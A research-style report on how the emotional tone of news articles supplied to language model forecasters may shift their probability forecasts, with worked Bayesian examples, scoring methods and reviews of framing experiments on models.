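# Sensitivity of language model forecasts to the emotional framing of supplied news

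## How language models forecast from news, and what emotional framing is

A language model can forecast an event by taking a yes-or-no question with a closing date, reading news articles about it, and returning a probability that the answer will be yes. In this report, a forecaster is such a model or a larger system built on one. A supplied article is any news text in the forecaster's input, whether a person put it there or the system's own search found it. Emotional framing means presenting given information in a particular emotional tone, such as alarmed, neutral or reassuring. The concern is that tone might change a forecaster's probability even when the facts are the same.

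Take an invented question: will dockworkers at the port of Halvik go on strike before 1 March? The forecaster gets one article, in one of two versions. Here is the alarmed one:

> Dread hangs over Halvik. Pay talks between the port and its 2,400 dockworkers ended on Tuesday without a deal, and the two sides meet again on Monday. The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February, a date now looming over the harbour. The last strike, in 2011, shut the port for nine miserable days.

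And the reassuring one:

> Halvik is taking it calmly. Pay talks between the port and its 2,400 dockworkers ended on Tuesday without a deal, and the two sides meet again on Monday. The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February, a date already in the harbour's diaries. The last strike, in 2011, shut the port for nine manageable days.

Both versions report the same failed round of talks, next meeting, ballot and past strike, with equal certainty, so they are approximately fact-matched. The tone effect is the forecast after the alarmed version minus the forecast after the reassuring one. If the forecaster answers 0.40 after the alarmed version and 0.31 after the reassuring one, the tone effect is +0.09.

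The listed facts give no reason for the forecasts to differ. The opening sentences do make a claim about the mood of a town, though, and a reporter's tone may be a clue to what the reporter knows, so some difference might be justified. But it isn't obvious that the word "looming" justifies a difference of nine points.

### From a question to a probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the forecasting system that many later ones follow. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) still treats that system's sequence of steps as representative of deployed forecasters.

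The system first asks GPT-4 for six search queries, using two prompts. With one prompt, GPT-4 writes queries directly. With the other, it first breaks the question into sub-questions, so a question about an election also leads to searches on campaign finances and the economy. The system sends every query, plus the question itself, to two news services and takes the top ten articles from each, within a date range that ends on the day of the simulated forecast.

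A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, then rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system discards anything that scores 3 or lower. To save money, the model is given only the title and the first 250 words. News writers tend to put the drama in headlines and opening lines, so tone could in principle decide whether an article gets through, although the prompt instructs the model to focus on the content and not the title. GPT-3.5 also condenses each surviving article to at most 100 words, with an instruction to keep any detail that would help with the question. The summary might leave out "Dread hangs over Halvik" or open with it, and only the saved summaries would show which.

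The system gives the forecasting model fifteen summaries, most relevant first, along with the question, its background, its dates and the exact conditions for a yes. With the most accurate prompt, the model restates the question, lists reasons for no and rates their strength, does the same for yes, weighs them, and writes down a first probability. It then checks that number for overconfidence, considers the base rate (how often events of this kind happen), and gives a final answer. The system collects six forecasts, three from GPT-4 under different prompts and three from a copy of GPT-4 that the team had trained further on reasoning from forecasts that beat the human crowd's.

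Finally, the system combines the forecasts using its own version of a trimmed mean. It halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and spreads the other half over the rest. With forecasts of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.70, the plain average is 0.405, while the trimmed version gives 0.70 a weight of one twelfth and comes out at about 0.38. Aggregation therefore removes much of the error if an article's alarmed tone distorts one forecast, but if it raises all six by nine percentage points, the average rises by the same amount.

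Leading systems now use many agents to search, each a run of a model that decides what to look up next. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents research the question separately and can base each query on the results of the last. A supervisor model reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements, and runs further searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the plain average of the agents' forecasts only when the supervisor reports high confidence. A statistical correction then moves the result away from 0.5.

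The Grok system from xAI is simpler. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes it as averaging eight independent forecasts from the model, each made with the option to search, with no supervisor and no correction. Cassi AI's system, which was at the top of a public leaderboard in July 2026, keeps more of the older design. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) lists its stages as generating sub-questions and queries, retrieving results, filtering them for relevance and recency, forecasting with several models, and using one more model to read their reasoning and produce the final number.

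The effect of tone is harder to isolate when agents choose their own searches, a problem the 2024 design mostly avoids. An agent that has just read about dread in Halvik may next search for "port strike disruption" when it would otherwise have searched for "Halvik pay offer". The two runs then contain different facts, so the difference between their forecasts reflects both the tone and the results of the second search.

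### Scoring a forecast and measuring a shift

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the Halvik forecaster answers 0.40 and the strike happens, the score is (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36; if there is no strike, it is 0.40² = 0.16. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual probability estimate.

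Supplied news can greatly improve a model's Brier score. Halawi and colleagues tested on questions that opened after their models' training cutoff, the date past which the training data holds no information. Without the extra training, their system scored 0.186 with retrieved articles and 0.206 without them. The gap was much wider for Alur and colleagues, who measured 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it on 64 prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025. The score of 0.361 is worse than a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 to every question.

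The Brier score cannot detect a tone effect. A forecast of 0.31 from the reassuring version would have scored better than 0.40 if no strike came and worse if one did. Over many questions, those gains and losses can offset each other, so a forecaster whose forecasts shift with the tone of its articles may still have an ordinary average score.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a probability of 0.30, about thirty of them happen. Alur and colleagues report that language models tend to hedge toward 0.5, so an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6.

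Changes in a forecast are better measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), than in percentage points. A move from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the chance of an event, while a move from 0.50 to 0.52 is trivial, though both are two percentage points. In log-odds, the first move is 0.71 and the second is 0.08. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) subtracts a model's log-odds before reading a study from its log-odds afterward, and uses the difference as that study's weight of evidence. The effect of tone can be measured the same way, as the difference in a model's log-odds after reading two versions of an article.

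The AIA system's final correction multiplies a forecast's log-odds by √3, about 1.73, so it would multiply any tone effect measured in log-odds by the same amount. Applied to the two Halvik forecasts, it would change 0.40 to 0.33 and 0.31 to 0.20. The correction alone would therefore increase the tone effect from nine percentage points to thirteen. A tester who records only the final output of such a system would measure the larger effect.

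### Kinds of framing

In the classic demonstration of framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group read about the same two programmes described by deaths instead of lives saved. The first meant that 400 people would die for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

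Tversky and Kahneman compare a frame to a vantage point. Two mountains may look different from different spots, but which one is taller should not depend on where the viewer stands. Likewise, which option is better should not depend on the wording. In their experiment, students chose between options whose probabilities were all stated. The experiment therefore tested what people prefer when the odds are fixed. It did not test whether wording changes what people think the odds are, which is what a forecaster has to estimate.

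"Framing" now covers two different things. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) separates equivalency framing, where logically equivalent words describe one fact (5 per cent unemployment, 95 per cent employment), from emphasis framing, where a speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others. Presenting a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety is emphasis framing, and people who change their minds between the two versions have been given different things to think about. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) cites a review in which about nine in ten frames from political communication experiments were emphasis frames, so this literature mostly provides evidence about the effects of content rather than tone.

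Tone is closer to equivalency framing, although the equivalence is less secure. "Two-thirds support it" and "one-third oppose it" are equivalent by arithmetic, provided nobody abstains. "A date now looming over the harbour" and "a date already in the harbour's diaries" are equivalent only because someone wrote them to be, and a careless rewrite would change that. Even arithmetically equivalent phrases can imply different things. Brugman points out that a speaker who mentions the two-thirds in favour, and not the third against, may be hinting at their own view.

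Three other properties of an article are easy to change by accident when changing its tone. The first is stance, the position a text takes for or against something. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labelled tweets for both and found that sentiment helps to identify stance but is not enough on its own. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the example "Romney will be a terrible president", which is negative in feeling but probably favourable to Barack Obama. *Stance Detection* (2023) quotes a writer who is delighted to see Donald Trump leave the White House, so the text is positive in feeling but against Trump. Sentiment and stance go together more often than not in ordinary writing, so a comparison of alarmed and calm articles from real newspapers will usually compare stances as well.

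Certainty is even easier to change by accident. Saying that the Halvik talks "collapsed" makes the sentence sound more alarmed, but it also suggests that the talks are over, which the meeting on Monday contradicts. The last of these is the source, which a tester can vary without changing the body of the text. Lu and Zhang took articles they had written to push forecasts upward and attributed the same texts to major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in their archive. The average shift was 0.21 under each label. The forecaster was a small open model, and a larger one might respond more to labels.

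The table takes the sentence "The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February" from the Halvik article and changes one property at a time.

| Property | Changed sentence |
|---|---|
| Tone | The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February, a date now looming over the harbour. |
| Stance | The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February, and it is right to. |
| Certainty | The union may hold a strike ballot on 14 February. |
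| Source | The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February, the port's press office said. |
| Emphasis | The same sentence as the headline, with Monday's meeting cut from the article. |

A forecaster has good reason to respond to the change in certainty and to the missing meeting, and perhaps to the press office. The open question is whether it has any reason to respond to the first row.

### Four patterns a tone effect could take

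If tone moves forecasts, it could do so in at least four ways. Each is plausible given the results of experiments that varied something other than the tone of a supplied article.

Alarming language might lead a model to assign higher probabilities to bad outcomes and lower ones to good outcomes. Johnson and Tversky (1983), in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, found a similar effect in people. Reading a short newspaper report of a tragic event raised their estimates of how often many other bad things happen. The subject of the report hardly mattered, and a report of a fatal stabbing raised estimates for homicide no more than for natural hazards. A happy story lowered estimates for bad events in general. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* likewise reports that people judge events that match their mood to be more likely.

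*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) offers a rough parallel for language models. It told a model to hold a positive, neutral or negative outlook before combining economists' forecasts. The positive outlook led to higher growth forecasts, especially around turning points, and the negative outlook led to higher inflation forecasts. But the emotion was in the instructions, which a model is supposed to follow, so the result is weak evidence about how emotional framing in articles affects forecasts.

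A second possibility is that an alarming tone raises the forecast probability of whatever event the article discusses, good or bad, by making it more prominent. Lu and Zhang found a similar effect from adding text. They gave the forecasters five balanced, on-topic articles per question as a placebo, to measure the effect of extra reading alone, and average forecasts rose by 0.03 to 0.07 in three forecasters built on small models. Only 15 per cent of their questions resolved yes and the forecasts were already too high, so the rise made them less accurate. Vivid writing might have the same effect, but this test can't show that because it varied only the amount of text.

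Alarmist language could also reduce an article's influence, because a forecaster might judge the article unreliable and give its facts less weight. The forecast would then move back toward what it would have been without the article. Whether this raises or lowers the forecast depends on which way the facts pointed, so a tester needs a forecast made without the article to recognise the effect.

Alarm might instead make forecasts more extreme in general, pushing those above 0.5 toward 1 and those below 0.5 toward 0. This would look much like the deliberate correction at the end of the AIA system, so there is reason to inspect forecasts before any such step.

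One question cannot tell these apart, but three about the same article can. Suppose that without the article the forecaster puts the strike at 0.25, a signed pay deal before 1 March at 0.70, and the holding of the ballot by 20 February at 0.55. A neutral version of the article moves them to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. Most people would call the strike bad and the deal good, and the ballot is neither; this general regard for the event is its outcome valence. The signs of the tone effect would then be:

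| If alarm... | Strike (0.25 → 0.40) | Deal (0.70 → 0.60) | Ballot (0.55 → 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises bad outcomes and lowers good ones | + | − | none |
| raises whatever the article discusses | + | + | + |
| makes the article less believed | − | + | − |
| pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1 | − | + | + |

Only the ballot distinguishes the last two rows, which would be identical with just the strike and the deal. A real forecaster may combine patterns, which would make the signs less clear. In three of the four rows, effects on different questions have opposite signs. A tester who averages the tone effect over a mixed set of questions, without first sorting them by outcome valence and starting forecast, could therefore get a figure close to zero even if tone changes the forecast on every question.

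## When a change of tone should change a forecast

A forecaster is sometimes right to respond to tone. Suppose the reporter in Halvik has spoken to a union official who expects the ballot to pass easily but refuses to go on the record. The newspaper prints only what it can source, so the reporter leaves out the official's prediction but writes the story in a grim tone. A reader who has followed this reporter for years would be right to take that tone as a sign of trouble.

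Staff at the US Federal Reserve write a narrative to accompany their numerical forecasts. Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2020), in *The Power of Narratives in Economic Forecasts*, scored the tone of that text and found that it predicted errors in the staff's forecasts of GDP and unemployment up to four quarters ahead. They report that the economy tended to do better than the numerical forecasts implied when the text was more favourable. van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues (2024), in *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, studied newspapers over a much longer period. They found that the sentiment of US economic coverage predicts growth in GDP and employment even after accounting for past economic conditions, and that it changes before the forecasts in a leading survey of professional forecasters do.

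Neither result isolates tone. A paragraph about layoffs may score as negative however calm the writing is, so the scores mix tone with facts that the numbers leave out. The results make it plausible that tone carries information, but they don't show how much it adds once a reader has all the facts.

### How far the forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives the size of the justified change. Put the strike at 0.30 before any article arrives. Suppose that, among disputes whose printed facts look like Halvik's, coverage is alarmed in 60 per cent of those that end in a strike and in 40 per cent of those that do not. Then:

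odds after = odds before × P(alarmed | strike) / P(alarmed | no strike)

The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.64, or a probability of about 0.39. A forecaster that stayed at 0.30 after reading alarmed coverage would be ignoring evidence.

If all coverage is either alarmed or reassuring, reassuring coverage has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.60 and should lower the forecast to about 0.22. The justified tone effect is then +0.17. The forecaster in the earlier example answered 0.40 and 0.31, a difference of 0.09, so it changed its forecast too little by this standard.

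If a coin flip decides the tone instead, alarmed coverage is equally common whether or not a strike follows, so the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.50 = 1 and the forecast should stay at 0.30. The text may be identical to that in the previous case, even though its tone was chosen differently.

The phrase "whose printed facts look like Halvik's" is important to this calculation. If reporters turn alarmed whenever pay talks fail, and failed talks often lead to strikes, then alarm would predict strikes well across all disputes. But when an article already reports the failed talks, a forecaster that raises its probability for both the report and the tone counts the failure twice.

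Copying creates a similar problem when a system reads many articles. Five reporters who independently adopt an alarmed tone would justify multiplying the odds by 1.5 five times, which raises the forecast from 0.30 to about 0.76. If five outlets have reprinted one agency's report, they justify multiplying the odds only once, which raises the forecast to 0.39.

### A forecaster that does not know about the coin

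In a tone test, the tester knows that a coin flip set the tone, but the model is usually given only the article. If alarmed articles tend to precede strikes in the news the model was trained on, an answer of 0.39 may be reasonable, and a tester who marks it as an error is judging the forecast by information the model didn't have.

This objection has a long history in research on human framing. Tversky and Kahneman argued that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, replied that the descriptions must be information equivalent as well as logically equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. In an example from their entry *Framing Effects*, people are more likely to mention a research team's success rate if the team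 is generally impressive and its failure rate if the team is poor, even if the two rates are equivalent. A manager who gives more money to the team described by its success rate may be drawing a sensible inference.

Evidence suggests that people do infer things this way. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and others read the reverse. They were then asked which group is naturally more skilled. Among readers who did not name these sentences as an influence, 77 per cent chose boys after the first version and 35 per cent after the second. Readers who scored better on a separate test of spotting such implications were more likely to follow them. Among readers who did name the sentences, the figures were 51 and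 29 per cent, so noticing the wording went with a weaker effect. In a second experiment, with groups that have no maths stereotype, the effect was no weaker among readers who noticed the wording, which suggests that people can detect an implication and then reject it if they have a reason to.

A language model trained on human writing could have learned the same associations between wording and circumstance. That would justify some tone effects, but not necessarily any particular one. A model might respond to "dread" because dread tends to precede strikes, or because the word raises its forecasts on any question, and one pair of forecasts isn't enough to tell which.

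The defence also weakens as rewriting becomes more likely. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that someone has randomised the article's tone at 50 per cent. On that estimate, alarmed coverage appears in 55 per cent of cases where a strike follows and 45 per cent of cases where none does, so the justified forecast falls from 0.39 to 0.34.

### Telling the model

The most direct reply is to give the forecaster the missing information. Both versions of the article would carry the same notice that someone rewrote the text for a test, chose its tone by coin flip, and kept the stated facts the same in both versions. The likelihood ratio is then 1 given the forecaster's information too. If the forecasts are still 0.40 and 0.31, and the gap is larger than the noise floor (the difference between forecasts from repeated runs of the same input), the forecaster has made an error. The notice may also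 lead it to give the facts less weight, but because both versions carry the notice, this should affect the level of the forecasts more than the difference between them.

Some current models can use a notice like this. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models to estimate 50 factual quantities after showing them a number that was too high or too low. The prompt said the same number came from either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. On an index where 0 means the number has no effect on the estimate and 1 means the estimate moves as far as the number does, GPT-6.1 Sol scored −0.03 with the random label and about 0.43 with the reliable one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.02 and about 0.49. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.95 with the random label, but its interval included zero.

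Other models fail even when the randomness is obvious. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model built for decisions, on a fixed shoplifting case preceded by a statement of the sum of two dice, and reports that the average sentence Jev implied changed with the dice. This change was not a reasonable inference, because dice carry no information about a shoplifter. Jev had also answered nine trick questions from a standard test of careful reasoning correctly in all 500 attempts at each, so doing well on such questions does not guarantee that a model will avoid the error.

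Telling a model to ignore something is weaker than explaining why it is uninformative, and the evidence on such instructions is mixed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which models grading answers drifted toward scores they had seen, even when told to disregard them. It also cites a study in which graders often ignored a wrong reference answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) let models consult a copy of themselves that had not seen a person's race or gender, which completely removes the influence of that information when a model uses the copy properly. When told to ignore race and gender, the two models consulted the copy in only 30 and 24 per cent of cases. Tone is harder to redact because it is in the same sentences as the facts.

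To find out whether a model has discounted the tone of a news story, a tester should check its forecasts rather than rely on its claim to have done so. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) examined 48 reasoning traces written after models had read a passage of limited relevance to a decision. In all 48, the model used the passage to support its recommendation, and in 25 it did so after stating a limitation of the evidence. In one trace, the model noted that the passage suggested a correlation, not a rule, but still used it to justify publishing after a single proofread.

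### Measuring what tone is worth

If a test tells the model that a coin flip decided the tone of each article, tone should not change its forecast. Real news comes with no such notice, so for a deployed forecaster it is better to compare how much tone changes its forecasts with how well tone actually predicts outcomes.

A tester could estimate how much a change of tone should shift a forecast by using questions that have already resolved. One forecaster would give a probability from a list of each article's facts, and separate raters would score the article's tone. A logistic regression would then predict the outcome from the log-odds of the facts-only forecast and the tone score. The coefficient on tone is the justified shift in log-odds for each step on the tone scale. If a change from reassuring to alarmed justifies a shift of 0.10 and the forecaster moves by 0.40, it is overreacting.

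How much a forecast should change with tone depends on the kind of writing the forecaster will read. Potì (2026), in *Narrative Forecasts*, found that analysts revise their forecasts in line with managers' tone on company earnings calls, and that these revisions lead to systematic errors. Federal Reserve staff's tone helps forecasters while managers' tone misleads them, perhaps because the staff write for their own policymakers and managers have a share price to think about. The tone of a strike report could be helpful like the staff's or misleading like the managers'.

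The evidential value of an alarmed tone can also change over time. According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, US news coverage has grown more negative in every state over the past half-century. If alarm becomes common in all coverage, it is less useful for telling likely strikes from likely settlements. If alarmed coverage came to precede 80 per cent of strikes and 70 per cent of settlements, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.14, and the justified forecast of a strike from 0.39 to 0.33. A model trained on older newspapers might still give alarm its former weight.

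Where nobody has measured how much tone helps predict the outcome, a tester can still report how far the forecast moved, for example, that it was nine percentage points higher after the alarmed version. This is useful to anyone worried about manipulation, because even if a forecaster's response to tone suits ordinary news, people who know it is reading them can shift its forecast through their choice of words. But users can't tell from the size of the shift alone whether the forecaster needs fixing.

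A tone effect therefore counts as an error if the forecaster has been told that the tone is random and its forecasts still differ by more than the noise floor. It also counts as an error if it is clearly larger or smaller than the measured predictive value of tone in the news the forecaster will be given. Without either kind of evidence, "tone sensitivity" is the right name for the result.

### Wording that changes the claim

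This assumes that the two versions make the same claims. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that existing work on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes to the facts. That mistake is easy to make with a few kinds of edit.

A change of tone should change a forecast when it changes a hedge. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions of likelihood into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but they gave "possible" an average of about 51, compared with about 37 for people, the widest gap for any expression. An editor who changes "a strike is unlikely" to "a strike is possible" to darken the mood also raises the stated probability, probably more for a model than for a human reader. A rewrite can also drop a hedge by accident.

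A more emotional verb can also add a causal claim. "Talks ended after the port withdrew its offer" gives only the order of events. "The port's withdrawal of its offer wrecked the talks" identifies the withdrawal as the cause, and a forecaster that accepts this should expect talks to revive if the offer returns. The second sentence is also more dramatic, but a change in the forecast would be a response to the causal claim.

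A tester can catch such edits by looking for a situation in which one version would be true and the other false. Such a situation exists for the causal verbs, since the talks might have failed over something else. It is hard to find one for "a date now looming over the harbour" and "a date already in the harbour's diaries".

A version of the story can contain only true sentences and still spoil the comparison by omitting context. For example, the full story might mention that the Halvik union has held three strike ballots since 2011 and has not gone on strike after any of them. A version in an alarmed tone that leaves this out loses the most useful base rate in the article. The tester also needs to list the facts in each version and confirm that the lists match.

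### Learned, or only reported

Attribution to a source is the borderline case with the most direct evidence. "The port has withdrawn its offer" and "someone said that the port has withdrawn its offer" differ by a few words, but the second gives a reader less reason to believe that the offer was withdrawn. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how much this difference affects language models.

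The materials came from a public dataset of everyday inferences. Each item has a short scene taken from an image caption, a hypothesis about it, and extra sentences that people wrote to make the hypothesis more or less likely. Jhang selected 240 scene-hypothesis pairs, each with one strengthening and one weakening sentence. A model first gave the probability of the hypothesis from the scene alone. In separate calls, it gave the probability again with one added sentence, preceded by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

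The main measure was average movement in the direction that the dataset marks as correct. If p₀ is the starting probability, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities given after the strengthening and weakening sentences, the measure is [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] / 2. The starting probability cancels, leaving (p₊ − p₋) / 2.

Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model and a way of running it. Two covered all 240 pairs and the rest covered 120. When the prompt presented the sentence as learned, forecasts from all 15 moved in the marked direction, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The movement was reliably smaller under "Someone said that" in 13 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the reduction of 0.9 points could be chance, and the small Qwen3.5-4B, which showed no reduction. Jhang had decided beforehand that a difference under five points would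 be too small to matter much, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite clearly exceeded five points.

The averages hide different patterns. The table gives the mean change in probability, in percentage points, for five of the configurations.

| Model | Strengthening, learned | Strengthening, "someone said" | Weakening, learned | Weakening, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
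| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol discounted hearsay mostly when it counted against the hypothesis, while OLMo-2 did so almost only when it counted in favour. If a tone test accidentally changes the attribution too, that change could therefore shift forecasts by different amounts depending on whether the facts support or oppose the hypothesis.

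Besides shrinking the models' response, "Someone said that" led to more movement in the wrong direction in all seven configurations that Jhang examined first. For OLMo-2, the share of such reversals rose from 16 to 22 per cent. In an extreme case from a later run, the scene showed two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence said the players were ten years old. A Gemma model's estimate fell from 80 per cent to 0 when the prompt presented this as something "learned", but rose from 80 to 100 when the prompt attributed it to someone. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may imply doubt, or may lead a model to reason about the speaker instead of the claim. The experiment did not test either explanation.

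Jhang also tested a second answer format, in which models listed five weighted estimates and Jhang took their weighted average. With this format, answers of 5 per cent or lower, or 95 or higher, were less common in every configuration. But in OLMo-2, the average response to a learned sentence also fell, from 20.0 points to 6.3. If a change of format reduces a tone effect, a tester should check whether it also reduces the response to facts.

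When Jhang put the same prompt to the same model twice, the two answers differed on average by 9.6 points for a locally run Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A single nine-point difference between either small model's forecasts for two versions of the Halvik article would therefore be weak evidence that tone had an effect.

None of this shows how far the models should have moved. The dataset labels only the direction of the change, and its original validators thought that about 9 per cent of the weakening sentences strengthened the hypothesis. A model that goes from 0.50 to 0.75 has treated the new sentence as three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. To judge whether that is too much or too little, Jhang would need the real ratio, or at least human probabilities for the same items, and the dataset has neither. EvolveCast, a study of real forecasting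 questions, uses revisions in a human community's forecasts as its reference, though the crowd can be wrong too. The wording comparison also lacks a reference for size. Hearsay deserves less weight than established fact, but the data don't show whether the discount should be two points or twenty.

A tone test with a disclosed coin flip does not need such a reference, because the correct difference between the two forecasts is zero.

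## Experiments on wording and emotion in language model judgements

In most of the published experiments closest to a tone test, a model makes a choice, gives a rating or assigns a label. Some experiments change the wording of a problem, some add an emotion to it, and a few rewrite whole news articles. None of them measures a model's estimate of the probability of a future event, so applying any of the results to forecasting requires a further assumption, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

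### Equivalent wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models the same voting problem in two wordings. Everyone votes for A or B. Those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if B gets less than half the vote. In the individual wording, the model read that it would survive if it chose A and might die if it chose B. In the group wording, it read that everyone would survive if more than half chose B, and that B's voters would die if more than half chose A. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the individual wording and 68.8 per cent with the group wording. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25 to 35 per cent.

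The rules are the same in both wordings, except in an exact tie, but a model that chooses differently between them is not necessarily making an error. Whether B is safe depends on how other people vote. If everyone is assumed to have read the same text, it could be reasonable to expect the promise that "everyone will survive" to draw votes to B, which would make B safe. Sher and McKenzie described inferences of this kind. The study is good evidence that wording can dominate a choice in many families of models, but it gives little reason to think the models were irrational.

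In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) adapted Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem into four scenarios, each with 600 people, 600 hectares or something similar at risk. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the gamble kept either everything or nothing. Gain wording described what the options would save, and loss wording described the same outcomes by what they would lose. All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1 chose it every time under gain wording and 38 per cent of the time under loss wording.

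In other runs, the models could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, before choosing. This is a little like a forecaster reading up on a question before answering it. With a limit of two cards, the gap between wordings shrank in every model. With a limit of four, it fell from 62 points to 4 in GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 in GPT-4o-mini.

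In the models that improved, the gap would have shrunk even if they were as sensitive to wording as before, so the smaller gap doesn't show that information makes models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, so they push a model toward the safe option under either wording. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so only the loss-worded choices had room to move. This seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over all versions of the scenarios, its gap fell from 30 points without cards to 8 with four, yet a regression on its choices put the effect of loss wording at about 2.1 in log-odds in both conditions. The same could happen to a forecaster whose articles push its forecasts close to 0 or 1, which is another reason to measure tone effects in log-odds.

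The size of the gap also depended on the exact phrasing. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping its numbers and its gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap differed between these versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Much of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after they read cards came from a single text, the outbreak in which 400 people "will die for certain". A tester who uses only one pair of articles could easily pick one whose phrasing has a similarly large effect.

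Models' advice is also sensitive to wording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as accepting a treatment or making an investment. Each gave either a chance of success between 20 and 80 per cent (gain wording) or the matching chance of not succeeding (loss wording), with all other details unchanged. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4 per cent of comparisons. Reversals between yes and no made up only 0.63 per cent, and the most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording.

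Zhang and colleagues also estimated roughly how much answers vary by chance, which most of these studies do not. When they gave three of the models the same conversational prompt repeatedly, the answers disagreed 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent when the wording also changed. Chance variation therefore explains only a small part of the effect. Stating both probabilities side by side removed most of the effect.

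The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 on average when the chance of success was 20 per cent, and by 0.11 when it was 80 per cent. These ratings are closer to forecasting than the advice is, since the models judged identical odds to be riskier when they were worded as losses. But a risk rating combines the likelihood of a bad outcome with its severity, and a forecaster should report only the likelihood.

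In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) held the evidence fixed and varied the question. For example, a model read a person's account of a legal problem and then said whether it was a courts question. Some versions asked this plainly, others negated it ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), and others added a premise that pointed toward the right or wrong answer. Nine open models averaged between 52 and 61 per cent on the yes-or-no questions, and none answered every version of even one case correctly.

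That zero is less serious than it looks, because each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions and a single error counted as failure. The averages are arguably more worrying, since a model that always answered yes would have scored 50 per cent. The multiple-choice questions measure the effect of phrasing more clearly. In versions that changed the phrasing without adding a premise, Mistral 7B was right 88 per cent of the time when the question named the correct option and 28 per cent when it named a wrong one. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B, the larger model, were 67 and 61 per cent, so its accuracy depended much less on phrasing, but it was less accurate than Mistral 7B when the question named the correct option.

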